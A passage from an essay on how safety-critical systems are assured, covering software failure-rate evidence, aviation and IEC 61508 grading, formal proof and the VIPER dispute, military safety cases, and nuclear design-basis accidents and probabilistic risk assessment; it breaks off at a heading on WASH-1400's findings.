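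The conclusion is narrower than the paper's title might suggest, because it depends on how often the program has to act. A flight control program handles ten or more inputs a second, so it has many chances to fail in a single flight. Butler and Finelli calculated that 16 days of testing would be enough for the same target if a program received one input a month and each input took a tenth of a second to test. They thought few real-time systems came close to this. Emergency shutdown systems come closer than flight controls, since testers can simulate in seconds an emergency that a plant may never have. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, put the practical limit of such testing at a failure probability of about 10⁻⁴, and noted that assessors had tested a reactor protection system this way. Demonstrating that probability at 99% confidence takes about 46,000 simulated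 emergencies.

The other paper, Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), considered several kinds of argument for a system's reliability, including testing, growth models, redundancy and good engineering practice. In their 2011 summary of the result, Littlewood and Strigini said that each kind hit a limit as the target became stricter. Combining them allowed stronger claims, though often still several orders of magnitude short of the target. When the claims fell short, society could do without the system, accept it with limited confidence, or set a less strict target and admit that this was a political decision about acceptable risk.

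Looking back after almost 20 years, they thought the message still held but the obstacle had partly changed. Computers had become cheap enough for developers to simulate very large numbers of tests. At one simulated emergency a second, for example, testing a target of 10⁻⁹ per demand would take 146 years on one machine but less than two months on a thousand. The greater doubt is whether the simulated emergencies resemble real ones, and whether the program that checks the answers is correct. Targets had also become stricter, from a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand for the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor to 10⁻⁹ for the proposed UK version of a newer design, the EPR.

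Littlewood and Strigini also clarified that their first paper had set no fixed limit on the reliability anyone could claim for software, though other writers had often cited it for a limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. They thought it absurd to apply one number both to a protection system with a few lines of code and to a national air traffic control system.

### Aviation: a grade without a failure rate

The figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour comes from aircraft certification. Rushby explains it with a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10⁷ hours in total. If each aircraft has ten subsystems, each with ten possible catastrophic failures, then 100 different failures are possible on every aircraft. If the fleet is expected to complete its life without any of them, each must have a rate no higher than about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

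Aircraft software follows DO-178, a standard from RTCA. Version B appeared in 1992, and version C replaced it in 2011 with few changes to the core text. Like IEC 61508, it grades software by what could happen if the software failed, from Level E (no safety effect) to Level A (loss of the aircraft). By Rushby's count, developers must meet 28 objectives under DO-178B for Level D software, 57 for Level C, 65 for Level B and 66 for Level A. But the standard has no table of failure rates for the levels. DO-178C, as quoted by Daniels and Tudor, states that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software".

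The refusal is more candid than a SIL table, but it leaves the same gap between the target and the evidence. Regulators still expect a catastrophic failure to be rarer than about 10⁻⁹ per hour, and they accept Level A software in systems where its failure would be catastrophic. Level C corresponds to a rate of about 10⁻⁵, and Rushby interpolates a rate of about 10⁻⁷ for Level B. He asks why the eight objectives that Level B adds to Level C should make failures a hundred times rarer, and why a more thorough kind of test coverage at Level A should make them a hundred times rarer again. Littlewood and Strigini object more bluntly that certifiers demand a very low probability of failure and, because nobody can prove it, accept other evidence that isn't sufficient.

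Defenders can cite Daniels and Tudor, who report that, in nearly 30 years, investigators had not blamed the loss of any airliner in passenger service on DO-178B or C software that failed to implement its requirements correctly. About 27,000 commercial jets were then in service. At Rushby's 3,000 hours a year each, a fleet of that size flies a billion hours in about 12 years. By the formula above, a billion hours without such a loss would support a rate below 4.6 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour at 99% confidence, compared with Rushby's allowance of about 10⁻⁷ for all catastrophic failures together.

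This is probably the best available evidence that strict development methods can produce very reliable software, but it applies to the industry as a whole rather than to any one program. The hours come from many programs and versions, some of the aircraft were designed before DO-178B, and pilots or backup systems may have dealt with software failures before they caused a crash. The record also does not help an assessor who must approve a new program before it has flown. It excludes accidents in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were unsafe. Daniels and Tudor's examples include the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which the software pushed the nose down after a sensor failed.

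Rushby describes a possible way to link development methods to failure rates, based on an idea of Littlewood's. An assessor can treat strict methods as evidence that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never fail however long it runs, rather than as evidence of a low failure rate. Only an imperfect program can fail, so the chance of failure on a random demand can't be greater than the chance that the program is imperfect. An assessor who puts the chance of imperfection at one in a thousand can therefore claim a failure probability of at most 10⁻³.

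The idea is most useful when a simple program monitors a complex one. Suppose the complex program fails on one demand in 10,000, and the assessor gives the monitor one chance in a thousand of being imperfect. Rushby cites a proof that the assessor may multiply these two numbers, which gives 10⁻⁷. Multiplying the two programs' failure rates would be a mistake, because they might fail on the same demands. The one in a thousand is still a judgement, but it is about whether the monitor contains faults, which reviews, proofs and tests all aim to find. None of these methods measures how often the remaining faults will cause a failure.

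### Whether software fails at random

Some engineers reject the calculations altogether. IEC 61508 classes all software failures as systematic, so a program that fails on some input will fail every time it receives that input. These engineers argue that the failures are therefore not random and have no rate to measure. Ladkin and Littlewood reply that the randomness comes from the inputs. If one input in a million triggers a fault, and inputs arrive in an unpredictable order, failures will also arrive unpredictably, at an average rate that testers can estimate. That rate applies to a particular use of the program, and the same program can have a very different rate in another use with different inputs.

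Daniels and Tudor think this assumes too much. In their first counterexample, a program adds one to a counter every time it runs and gives a wrong answer when the counter passes 65,535 and returns to zero. It works 65,535 times in a row, which is more than the 46,000 successes that Ladkin and Littlewood's table requires for SIL 4 on demand. Its average failure rate of one in 65,536 runs is even within the SIL 4 band, but the program is certain to fail for whoever needs it on run 65,536.

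Daniels and Tudor's other well-known example is a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failing, then failed on 29 February 2020. They write that observers would have had a high degree of confidence in it before it failed. The formula doesn't support that confidence, since 35,040 hours is too short even for SIL 1. But a maker with a thousand copies in use over the same period would have logged 35 million hours, enough for SIL 2 in Ladkin and Littlewood's table, and all thousand would have failed on the same day.

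Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, answers that the method is sound and that both examples misuse it. The mathematics applies only if each trial is independent of earlier ones. A counter that carries over from one run to the next makes the trials dependent, and developers of protection systems avoid this by resetting all memory before each run. In the leap-year example, the date is an input. Every future date is outside the range the testers have observed, so past success supports no conclusion about it.

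Ladkin is right about the mathematics, but whether engineers can tell when they are breaking the rules is a harder question. Ladkin and Littlewood themselves describe a worrying case. A developer had tried to avoid any dependence on satellite navigation signals and assured assessors that the program had none. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. Developers can't check whether the test record covers an input they don't know about.

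Ladkin and Littlewood are also pessimistic about the client with the operating system. Each session, from start-up to shutdown, contains a long sequence of inputs that has probably never occurred before and never will again. For the old record to count, inputs in the new use would need to follow the same distribution as before. Annex D requires only a "similar" pattern of use, but Ladkin and Littlewood insist on an identical one, because a single new input could switch the program into a maintenance mode in which it no longer does its job. They could not see how the client would show that the patterns were identical.

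The method's advocates therefore come close to agreeing with its critics about complex software. Both sides also accept the method in some simple cases. Daniels and Tudor say it may work for an interlock with no memory, and Ladkin's main example is a reactor shutdown device that resets after each use. Both sides warn against looking up a number in Annex D and applying it without further work.

They differ more on what engineers should do instead. Daniels and Tudor recommend mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, supported by testing. Tudor's company sells tools for this, and one performed well in the trial their paper reports. Proof can rule out the counter error if the specification covers it, but it can't give a failure rate and doesn't correct unsafe requirements.

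Ladkin replies with the case of a colleague, Michael, whose company makes sensors for industrial plants. The sensors contain software written before the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, and in decades of use none has failed because of that software. By Ladkin's account, the standard would nominally require the company to rewrite the software by the approved methods before using the sensors in a new safety application. That would replace a program that has a long clean record with one that has almost no record and may have a new bug. Without some way to count operating experience, an assessor has no grounds for preferring the old program.

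### Required level and achieved capability

According to IEC, the third edition of IEC 61508 distinguishes more clearly between the required SIL and systematic capability (SC), the second edition's four-step grade for confidence in how a component was developed. A safety function's required SIL describes what the plant needs. A grade of SC 3 means that a component was developed rigorously enough for use in a SIL 3 function, as long as the buyer follows its safety manual.

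A safety function usually depends on every component in a chain, so the weakest component limits the function's SIL. If a pressure sensor has SC 3 and the valve controller has SC 2, the function can reach no higher than SIL 2, however reliable the hardware is. If both have SC 3 but the valve sticks too often, the hardware calculation can still limit the function to SIL 2. Advertising a "SIL 3 sensor" obscures this distinction, because a sensor alone does not carry out the function and its SC 3 grade is not a failure rate.

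Keeping the terms apart discourages buyers from treating a record of good practice as a failure rate, but it does not supply the missing evidence. A SIL 4 function that runs continuously still has a target below 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. Its software can contribute to those failures, but SC 4 provides no software failure rate to include in the calculation.

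## Assurance: from required proof to the safety case

Because testing cannot confirm the strictest failure rates, some engineers in the 1980s turned to evidence that does not depend on counting failures. They wrote a *formal specification*, which states in mathematical notation what a program must do, and then tried to prove that the program does it. The survey *Formal methods* presents such proofs as a way to give software development the certainty of mathematics.

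The UK Ministry of Defence made proof compulsory in its interim Defence Standard 00-55 of April 1991, which required suppliers of safety-critical software to write a formal specification and prove properties of both the specification and the code. The standard grew out of work inside the ministry in the early 1980s, and the draft released in 1989 was controversial, according to *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56*. In April 1989 a minister told Parliament that consultation would settle how far formal methods would be mandatory (Hansard, 1989). In *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, Fenton and Neil (1998) called 00-55 "highly contentious" and noted that DO-178B and the draft of IEC 61508 mentioned formal methods only as an option for the most critical components. The ministry replaced the interim standard with a second issue, *Requirements for Safety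 Related Software in Defence Equipment* (Ministry of Defence, 1997).

### What a proof covers

Suppose a ship's computer warns the crew when the wind is too strong for a helicopter to land. The specification requires the warning to be on exactly when the wind speed is greater than the limit. The program turns the warning on if wind > limit and turns it off otherwise.

To prove the program correct, an engineer checks each path through it. The program turns the warning on when the wind is above the limit and off when the wind is at or below it, as specified. There are no other paths, so the program meets its specification for every possible wind and limit.

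If the programmer had typed ≥ instead of >, the proof would fail where the wind speed exactly equals the limit. Testers could easily miss this error. If the sensor reports a thousand different speeds and a tester tries a hundred at random, there is about a 90% chance that none of them is the limit.

But a proof only shows that the program meets its specification, and the specification may be wrong. A helicopter may land safely in a 30-knot headwind but not in a 30-knot crosswind. If the specification leaves out wind direction, a program that meets it will still let a crew land in a dangerous crosswind. This gap is serious because inadequate specification was the most common cause of the incidents HSE analysed.

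The proof also treats "wind" as the real wind, when it is only a number from a sensor that may have iced up. It assumes that the processor executes each instruction as its manual describes. Many proofs of code show only that the answer is right if the program finishes, so engineers have to show separately that no loop runs forever. Finally, the proof itself may contain a mistake, because an engineer working by hand can overlook a case and a proof tool can have bugs.

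### The VIPER dispute

The ministry's research laboratory at Malvern tried to ensure that a processor would behave as its manual described. Cullyer explained in *Hardware integrity* that makers of commercial microprocessors documented their instructions imprecisely and changed the designs of chips already on sale. The laboratory therefore designed its own simple processor, VIPER, and described it at several levels, from what each instruction should do down to the individual logic gates. If each level matched the one above, the gates would carry out the instructions as specified.

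*Application of formal methods to the VIPER microprocessor* (Cullyer and Pygott, 1987) stated that the designers had used formal methods throughout to prove that the gates conformed to the top-level specification. The next year, a minister told Parliament that he expected VIPER to be used in critical defence equipment from the early 1990s (Hansard, 1988).

The computer-checked proof was narrower. Cohn's *A proof of correctness of the Viper microprocessor* (1987) described a machine-generated proof that the first two levels were equivalent. Outside reviewers later found that machine-assisted proofs linked some of the levels but that the verification was incomplete.

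Charter Technologies, a small company that had licensed VIPER, sued the ministry in 1991 over its claims about the chip. According to Hansard (1991), the MP Tam Dalyell asked in June about the ministry's announcements on VIPER's reliability and its dealings with Charter, and the minister had nothing to add. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie wrote about the dispute in *Nature* that summer, in *The fangs of the VIPER*. Charter went into liquidation before the case came to trial, so no judge ruled on what counts as a proof.

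The two sides could honestly disagree about the word "proof" because people use it differently. To a logician, a proof is a chain of machine-checkable steps from stated axioms. Most mathematicians accept an argument that convinces other experts, even if it leaves out routine steps. A customer who reads that a chip is "proved correct" will probably assume it is guaranteed to work. Even a complete chain of machine-checked proofs would not have guaranteed that, because it would have covered only a description of the gates, not the physical chip. Cohn's *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* uses VIPER to examine these limits.

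Engineers have since completed much more ambitious processor proofs. IoT Insider's *lowRISC announces formal verification for CHERIoT-Ibex* describes one that holds for all possible executions of the design, but the article still advises against relying on any one technique alone.

### A project that did what 00-55 asked

Suppliers had complained that the proofs 00-55 demanded were unrealistic. SHOLIS, which warns a ship's crew when conditions are outside the safe limits for helicopter operations, was the first system built to try to meet the whole interim standard. Praxis Critical Systems developed the software in 1996 and 1997. King, Hammond and colleagues report in *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* that the specification needed about 150 proofs, which filled 500 pages. For the code, one tool generated about 9,000 small theorems and another proved about 76% of them automatically.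 Engineers proved nearly all the rest with an interactive tool. They left out a few that repeated earlier proofs and some that depended on unavailable formal descriptions of hardware devices.

A seminar slide titled *Fault Breakdown* lists the faults found and the effort spent in each phase. The last column below shows the faults found per unit of effort.

| Phase | Share of faults found | Share of effort | Faults relative to effort |
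|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of the specification | 16% | 2.5% | 6.4 |
| System validation test | 21.5% | 9.5% | 2.3 |
| Proof of the code | 5.25% | 4.5% | 1.2 |
| Unit test (testing parts separately) | 15.75% | 25% | 0.6 |

For the same effort, proving the specification found about ten times as many faults as unit testing. This somewhat overstates the advantage of the specification proofs, because they were done early, when more faults were left to find. The comparison also doesn't account for how dangerous the faults were, and three of the four people who reported the results worked for Praxis, which sold the proof tools. Formal testing found about 40% of all the faults, compared with 21% for the two kinds of proof together, so the project still needed formal testing.

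Still, SHOLIS weakens the complaint that 00-55 required the impossible. The two kinds of proof took 7% of the effort on a program with about 27,000 declarations and statements. Chapman wrote in *Industrial Experience with SPARK* that the work needed skilled staff, but that they needed only the qualifications expected of any engineer on a safety-critical project. Ladkin (2016) pointed out in *Data on Proof effectiveness from real projects* that the tools had also improved since then.

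### Why the ministry dropped the requirement

The requirement for proof was harder to apply to software that the contractor had not written. A supplier could plan a new program around proof, as Praxis did, but could hardly do the same for a commercial operating system whose maker would not release the source code. Hamilton (2005), in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*, said the ministry's new approach gave more flexibility, especially for systems with off-the-shelf components.

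The doubts about whether stricter methods make software safer were also a reason not to prescribe any method. Fenton and Neil complained that software standards almost ignored the product, and Weaver, McDermid and Kelly's *Software Safety Arguments* discussed a proposal to judge software by evidence about the software itself. According to McDermid's *Evolution of the UK Defence Safety Standards*, pressure for change also came from industry's experience with the existing rules and from a programme inside the ministry called Standards Breakthrough.

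The ministry made the change through a companion standard, 00-56, which dealt with the safety of whole systems. Its third issue, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (Ministry of Defence, 17 December 2004), set goals and let contractors choose their methods, provided they could justify the result. *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (Jolliffe, 2014) records that the ministry declared 00-55 obsolete on 29 April 2005. Contractors could still offer formal proof, but it was now one of several kinds of evidence.

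### The safety case

Contractors had to present their evidence in a *safety case*. The fourth issue of the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that makes "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe" for a given use in a given environment. AI developers have since borrowed the idea.

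The safety case came from nuclear licensing. After the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, Parliament passed a law in 1959 that required operators of commercial reactors to hold a licence. To get and keep one, an operator had to give inspectors a written justification of the plant's safety. The inspectors judged the operator's reasoning rather than just checking the plant against a detailed rulebook.

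The best-known extension followed the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea, which killed 167 people in July 1988. The day shift had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance. The night shift did not know this and started the pump, and the gas that escaped exploded. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, criticised both the platform's system for handing over such work and the government's inspections, which had been too superficial to find the weakness. In 1990 he recommended that each operator be required to show that its own platform was safe. Regulations made this compulsory in 1992.

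Fenton and Neil quote an earlier definition by Shaw, in which the operator's argument is "aimed at identifying the risks" and showing that the operator understands and controls them. The ministry's definition puts more weight on the conclusion that the system is safe, a difference that matters for the main criticism of safety cases.

### Claim, argument and evidence

The main claim for the helicopter warning system might be that, on one class of ship, it warns the crew whenever the wind exceeds the selected helicopter's limit. The argument is that the crew goes without a warning only if the stored limit is wrong, the wind reading is wrong, the program fails to turn on the alarm, or the crew does not notice it. The main claim then depends on four smaller claims, each of which needs evidence.

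| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The stored limits are right | Flight trials; a second person's check of every entry | A modified rotor changes the safe limit |
| The wind readings are accurate | Calibration records; comparison of two sensors at sea | The ship's structure shelters both sensors |
| The program turns on the alarm when the reading is above the limit | Mathematical proof; tests on the ship's own computer | A fault in the proof tool, or in the tool that turns the code into machine instructions |
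| The crew notice the alarm | Trials at night with the engines running | The crew have muted it after false alarms |

The proof that 00-55 made compulsory is now half the evidence in one row. It may be the strongest evidence in the table, but it does not strengthen a weak claim about the sensors. The 2007 standard also requires *diverse* evidence, so that an error in one item does not invalidate the whole argument. This is why the third row has tests as well as a proof.

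Writing out the argument also lets readers challenge it. The word "only" is wrong in this argument, because the crew would get no warning if the display lost power. A fifth claim could cover loss of power, as could a stated assumption that another system on the ship supplies it. ASEMS's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, part of the ministry's guidance, describes two kinds of diagram for setting out such arguments and recommends recording how the arguments depend on other systems.

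The method gives no rule for how much evidence is enough. An abstract on the 2007 standard, *Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4*, calls this one of the most subtle questions in constructing a safety argument. A contractor who had followed 00-55 could point to a list of required work, but under 00-56 both sides had to judge each case, and Hamilton expected this to require new skills.

### When the case is only paperwork

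An engineer who must persuade others that a system is safe may look mainly for evidence that it is. The official review of a British military crash found something similar.

In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely leaked onto a hot pipe. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet between 2001 and 2005 that should have caught the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the review, reported in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and so had treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified when it presented the work as complete. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had not checked the work properly.

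Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but calling them "risk cases", to keep attention on what could go wrong. He also wanted them to be shorter and easier to follow, with more involvement from the people who operated the aircraft. His proposal is closer to Shaw's definition than to the ministry's.

Defenders of the safety case can also argue that a checklist would not have done better, because a team convinced that an aircraft is safe can tick boxes as carelessly as it can write arguments. Because the Nimrod hazards were on record, investigators could later see which ones the team had left unresolved. Such a record helps establish who was at fault after an accident, but it did not protect the crew of XV230.

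The ministry's other answer is to make contractors look for evidence against their own case. The 2007 standard already required them to investigate operating data that might refute the case and to act if it did. The eighth issue, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), goes further and requires engineering work "capable of detecting counter-evidence". This is probably the better remedy, since it changes what engineers do, whereas a new name would mainly change the document's title. But someone competent still has to check that they looked hard enough, and the Nimrod case shows that hiring an independent adviser does not guarantee such a check. The ministry did not adopt the new name in its main definition, and ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) still defines a safety case in the words of 2007.

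### The return of 00-55

After 2005 the ministry expected 00-56 to provide guidance on buying and developing safety-related software, but Jolliffe writes that this "proved elusive" despite several attempts. A group led from the University of York made one of those attempts. *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, by Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, introduced a guide to meeting 00-56 with software. Meanwhile, the obsolete 00-55 remained one of the most frequently downloaded defence standards. The ministry wanted clarity and consistency in its software contracts, and decided to bring 00-55 back.

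The new version appeared in December 2014, almost ten years after the ministry had withdrawn the old one. It did not restore compulsory proof. DE&S's *Defence Standards 00-56, 00-55 and 00-27* (2015), a bulletin from the ministry's procurement arm, lists five objectives, such as showing, with confidence that matches the software's contribution to the risk, that the software meets its safety requirements. Contractors were to meet these objectives by using an existing "open" standard, for example IEC 61508 or DO-178. The Military Aviation Authority welcomed the result in a notice, MAA (2015), and said that the two defence standards together now gave "a clear requirement" for such software.

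The Ministry of Defence kept the safety case but brought back prescribed methods to support it. Its *Defence Code of Practice (DCOP) 109 Software and Programmable Hardware* (2026), which covers munitions, calls a rigorous development process the only viable way to deal with hazards from software bugs. It names IEC 61508 as the first choice among three standards the ministry has already assessed. The doubts about what a safety integrity level (SIL) shows also apply when contractors choose that standard.

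Before signing a contract, the parties must agree on a standard and on the extent and depth of the evidence. The 2026 code says these two requirements are the most often overlooked, and warns that without advance agreement on the evidence, the evidence the ministry receives is likely to be poor or missing.

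## The credible accident: why large reactors made the design basis inadequate

A safety case covers only the accidents that someone thought to include, so nuclear regulators tried to list them in advance. A *design basis accident* is an accident that designers must ensure the plant can withstand without exceeding set limits on the release of radioactivity. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress abolished it in 1974, originally called these "maximum credible accidents" (Bartel, 2016, *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*). Loss of the plant's outside power supply counted as credible, but a meteorite strike, though possible, did not, so designers could ignore it.

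Engineers call this approach *deterministic design* because they assume the accident happens and do not calculate how often. The classic case is a complete break in the largest pipe that carries cooling water to the reactor. Under a rule from January 1974, designers must assume that the plant also loses either its outside power or its own generators, and that the most damaging single fault occurs in the emergency cooling system. They must then show that the metal tubes around the fuel stay below 2,200°F (1,204°C). Apostolakis (2005) explains in *PRA*, a lecture on the history of probabilistic risk assessment, that a single failure was assumed in order to achieve high reliability without quantifying it.

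The AEC also relied on *defence in depth*, the use of several independent barriers or safety measures so that no single failure causes harm. In a water-cooled reactor, sealed metal tubes hold the fuel, a thick steel vessel holds the tubes, and a nearly airtight containment building surrounds the vessel. Emergency cooling protects these barriers, and evacuation plans exist in case they all fail.

In the late 1940s the AEC's advisers relied mainly on distance. Their formula kept the public at least 0.01 × √P miles from a reactor, where P is its power in kilowatts. That gave 5 miles for a 250-megawatt weapons reactor at Hanford, in Washington state. For a reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat, about the size utilities were ordering by the late 1960s, it would have given about 17 miles, far from the cities that needed the electricity. A strong containment building let utilities build closer,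 provided the building held during an accident.

Regulators assumed that the containment building would hold in every credible accident. In *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Wellock (2021) quotes Alvin Weinberg, the longtime director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, on what this assumption meant: "The consequence of even the worst accident was zero."

### The melted core

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because the radioactive fragments left by fission go on decaying. The heat soon drops to a few percent of the operating level, but 2% of 3,000 megawatts is still 60 megawatts. If nothing removes that heat, the fuel eventually melts.

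In 1966 the AEC was reviewing plans for two large reactors, at Dresden in Illinois and Indian Point in New York. Its experts realised that in reactors of this size a melted core might have enough energy to melt through the steel vessel and then breach the containment building. Engineers named the problem the "China syndrome", after a joke that the molten mass would carry on to China.

In a large reactor, a single failure, the loss of emergency cooling, could destroy the fuel, the vessel and the containment one after another. This damaged the safety argument more than a weak containment wall would have, because defence in depth depends on the barriers being independent.

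The experts disagreed about the remedy. Some of the AEC's advisers wanted even stronger containment and a greater variety of safety systems. General Electric (GE), which had designed the Dresden reactor, wanted enough duplicate emergency cooling to prevent major core damage, and containment designed on the assumption that the cooling would work. GE also argued, correctly as it turned out, that the AEC's list overlooked small mishaps that could lead to a serious accident. Clifford Beck, an adviser on the AEC's regulatory side, replied that GE did not see the value of "independent lines of defense which differ in nature and in objective".

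The AEC refused to relax the containment requirements in exchange for better cooling. But one of its task forces endorsed making emergency cooling so reliable that a meltdown was not credible, and the AEC shifted its research from molten cores to testing the cooling systems. It also weakened its draft design rules. The 1965 draft required the containment to survive even if emergency cooling failed completely, while the 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin" against such a failure.

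The AEC kept the word "credible" but changed what engineers had to show. Before 1966, they could defend a reactor's safety by calculating whether a building would withstand a given pressure. Afterwards, they had to argue that a meltdown was too unlikely to matter, and nobody had a reliable estimate of its probability.

### Early attempts at a number

The AEC had been looking for such a figure for years. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated for Congress what would happen if a reactor suddenly lost its coolant and both the emergency cooling and the containment failed. Its report, WASH-740, concluded that the accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. The AEC polled experts on the probability and settled on roughly one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. Bartel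 adds that some experts refused to give a number because that would suggest it could be known.

Brookhaven began an update in 1964. The results were even worse, with perhaps 45,000 deaths in the worst case, because reactors had become larger. To put these results in context, the AEC obtained two estimates of the probability of a major accident. Planning Research Corporation, working from very limited operating data, concluded that there would be at most one in 500 reactor-years. A short record can't support a much lower limit, but this one left open the possibility that a fleet of 1,000 reactors would have two major accidents a year.

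The other estimate combined judgement, failure data and diagrams of the plant's systems, and put the probability of a major accident between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per reactor-year. Even at 10⁻⁸, a reactor would have one every 100 million years on average. The two estimates differed by a factor of at least 200,000. Wellock reports that the regulatory staff judged both estimates useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

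A narrower question produced an even wider disagreement. Reactors have a system that stops the fission reaction by quickly inserting control rods, and plants need it after ordinary upsets, such as an interruption in the water supply to the steam generators. Each plant typically had such an upset every year. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, estimated that the shutdown system failed about once in a thousand attempts. For the 1,000 reactors that the United States might build, that meant:

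1,000 reactors × 1 upset per reactor per year × 1/1,000 = 1 failed shutdown per year

GE put the chance of failure at 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, or about one in 400 trillion. At that rate, the same 1,000 reactors would have one failed shutdown in about 400 billion years. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC technical adviser, called GE's estimate "nonsense". Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put the chance between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

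The easiest way to get a number like GE's is to assume that components fail independently. If five relays each fail once in a thousand attempts, all five will then fail together once in 10¹⁵ attempts. Epler had allowed for common causes of failure, such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect that affected every relay. Such a defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. Knight and Leveson later showed that it is also a mistake to assume that separately written programs fail independently.

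The dispute led the AEC's staff to set an informal target of 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year for a major accident and 10⁻⁷ for any one scenario. Nobody could verify that a reactor met these targets. Demonstrating a rate below 10⁻⁷ at 99% confidence takes 46 million reactor-years without a failure, by the formula used earlier for software. With 1,000 reactors, that is 46,000 years.

### Farmer's curve

F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear expert, thought it illogical to divide accidents into credible and incredible ones. In a 1967 paper, he pointed out that one fault can have many outcomes. After a pipe breaks, the plant may shut down and cool safely, the cooling may start late, or the cooling may fail and let radioactivity escape. Calling the break "credible" does not settle which of these outcomes the design should cover.

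Farmer proposed plotting every accident on a graph by how much iodine-131 it would release and how often it would happen. Iodine-131 is a radioactive material that poses a major threat to health after a reactor accident. A downward-sloping line marked the limit, and a design was unacceptable if any of its accidents fell above the line.

If only the average release per year mattered, an accident ten times as large would have to be ten times as rare. Farmer believed the public minded one large accident more than many small ones, so he bent the line to require large accidents to be rarer still. Suppose a release is acceptable once in 1,000 years. A proportional limit would allow a release ten times as large once in 10,000 years, but a bent line might allow it only once in 30,000.

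Farmer's curve removes the need to declare any accident impossible. But it requires a frequency for each accident, and attempts in the 1960s had shown that these frequencies were hard to estimate.

### How a probabilistic risk assessment works

*Probabilistic risk assessment* (PRA) estimates how often accident sequences will occur and how much harm they will do. It calculates the rate of a rare event from the rates of common ones. By 1975, US commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown. At 95% confidence, that record ruled out only meltdown rates above about one per 67 reactor-years. Engineers had far more data on broken pumps, stuck valves and power cuts.

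In 1953 GE's head of statistics at Hanford had already proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and combining their probabilities. GE found within eight months that it couldn't get realistic results. Bartel says this was partly because GE's statisticians knew too little about reactors and its engineers knew too little about statistics. By the early 1970s analysts had better computers, more data and a method of diagramming chains of failures, which Bell Labs had developed for ballistic missiles in 1962.

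The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known as WASH-1400, was the first full probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of nuclear plants. One of its accident sequences starts when a plant loses its outside electricity, which happened about once every five reactor-years.

The analysts next draw an *event tree*, which branches wherever a safety system may work or fail. After losing outside power, the reactor shuts down and auxiliary pumps have to supply water to carry away the remaining heat. The chance that they fail is 0.00015. If they do, the plant's normal cooling system can still take over, provided outside power returns within about an hour. The chance that power doesn't return in time is 0.2.

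| Do the auxiliary pumps work? | Does outside power return within an hour? | Calculation | Frequency per reactor-year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not needed | 0.2 × 0.99985 | about 0.2 | Core stays cool |
| No | Yes | 0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.8 | 0.000024 | Core stays cool |
| No | No | 0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 | 0.000006 | Core melts |

By this calculation, the sequence melts the core about once in 170,000 reactor-years.

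Plants had too little experience of whole systems failing for analysts to measure the 0.00015 directly, so they calculated it with a *fault tree*, which works backwards from a system's failure to the component failures that could cause it. WASH-1400 illustrates the method with a loss of electric power to all the safety systems. These systems need alternating current (AC) to run and direct current (DC) for their controls, so losing either disables them. If each fails with a probability of 0.001, the analyst adds the two and gets 0.002.

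AC power fails only if the outside supply and the plant's diesel generators both fail, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If the outside supply is unavailable 2% of the times the plant needs it and the diesels fail 5% of the time, the chance of losing both is 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.001. But if a flood disables both on one further occasion in a thousand, the chance of losing AC power doubles to 0.002, and the total for all electric power rises to 0.003.

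The blackout sequence contains a real example of such a dependency. When outside power was available, the auxiliary pumps failed about 4 times in 100,000. When it was not, they failed 15 times in 100,000, largely because some of the pumps were electric and the plant shared one of its diesel generators with the reactor next door. An analyst who used the first figure for a blackout would have underestimated the meltdown rate by a factor of almost four.

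The last stage is to work out where the radioactivity goes. In the blackout sequence, there is about a 50% chance that power returns soon enough to run the containment's safety systems. If it does not, there is about a 60% chance that the building bursts from the pressure. The sequence therefore causes a large release about twice in a million reactor-years. To estimate deaths and injuries, the team used 140,000 combinations of releases, weather records and census data.

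### What WASH-1400 found

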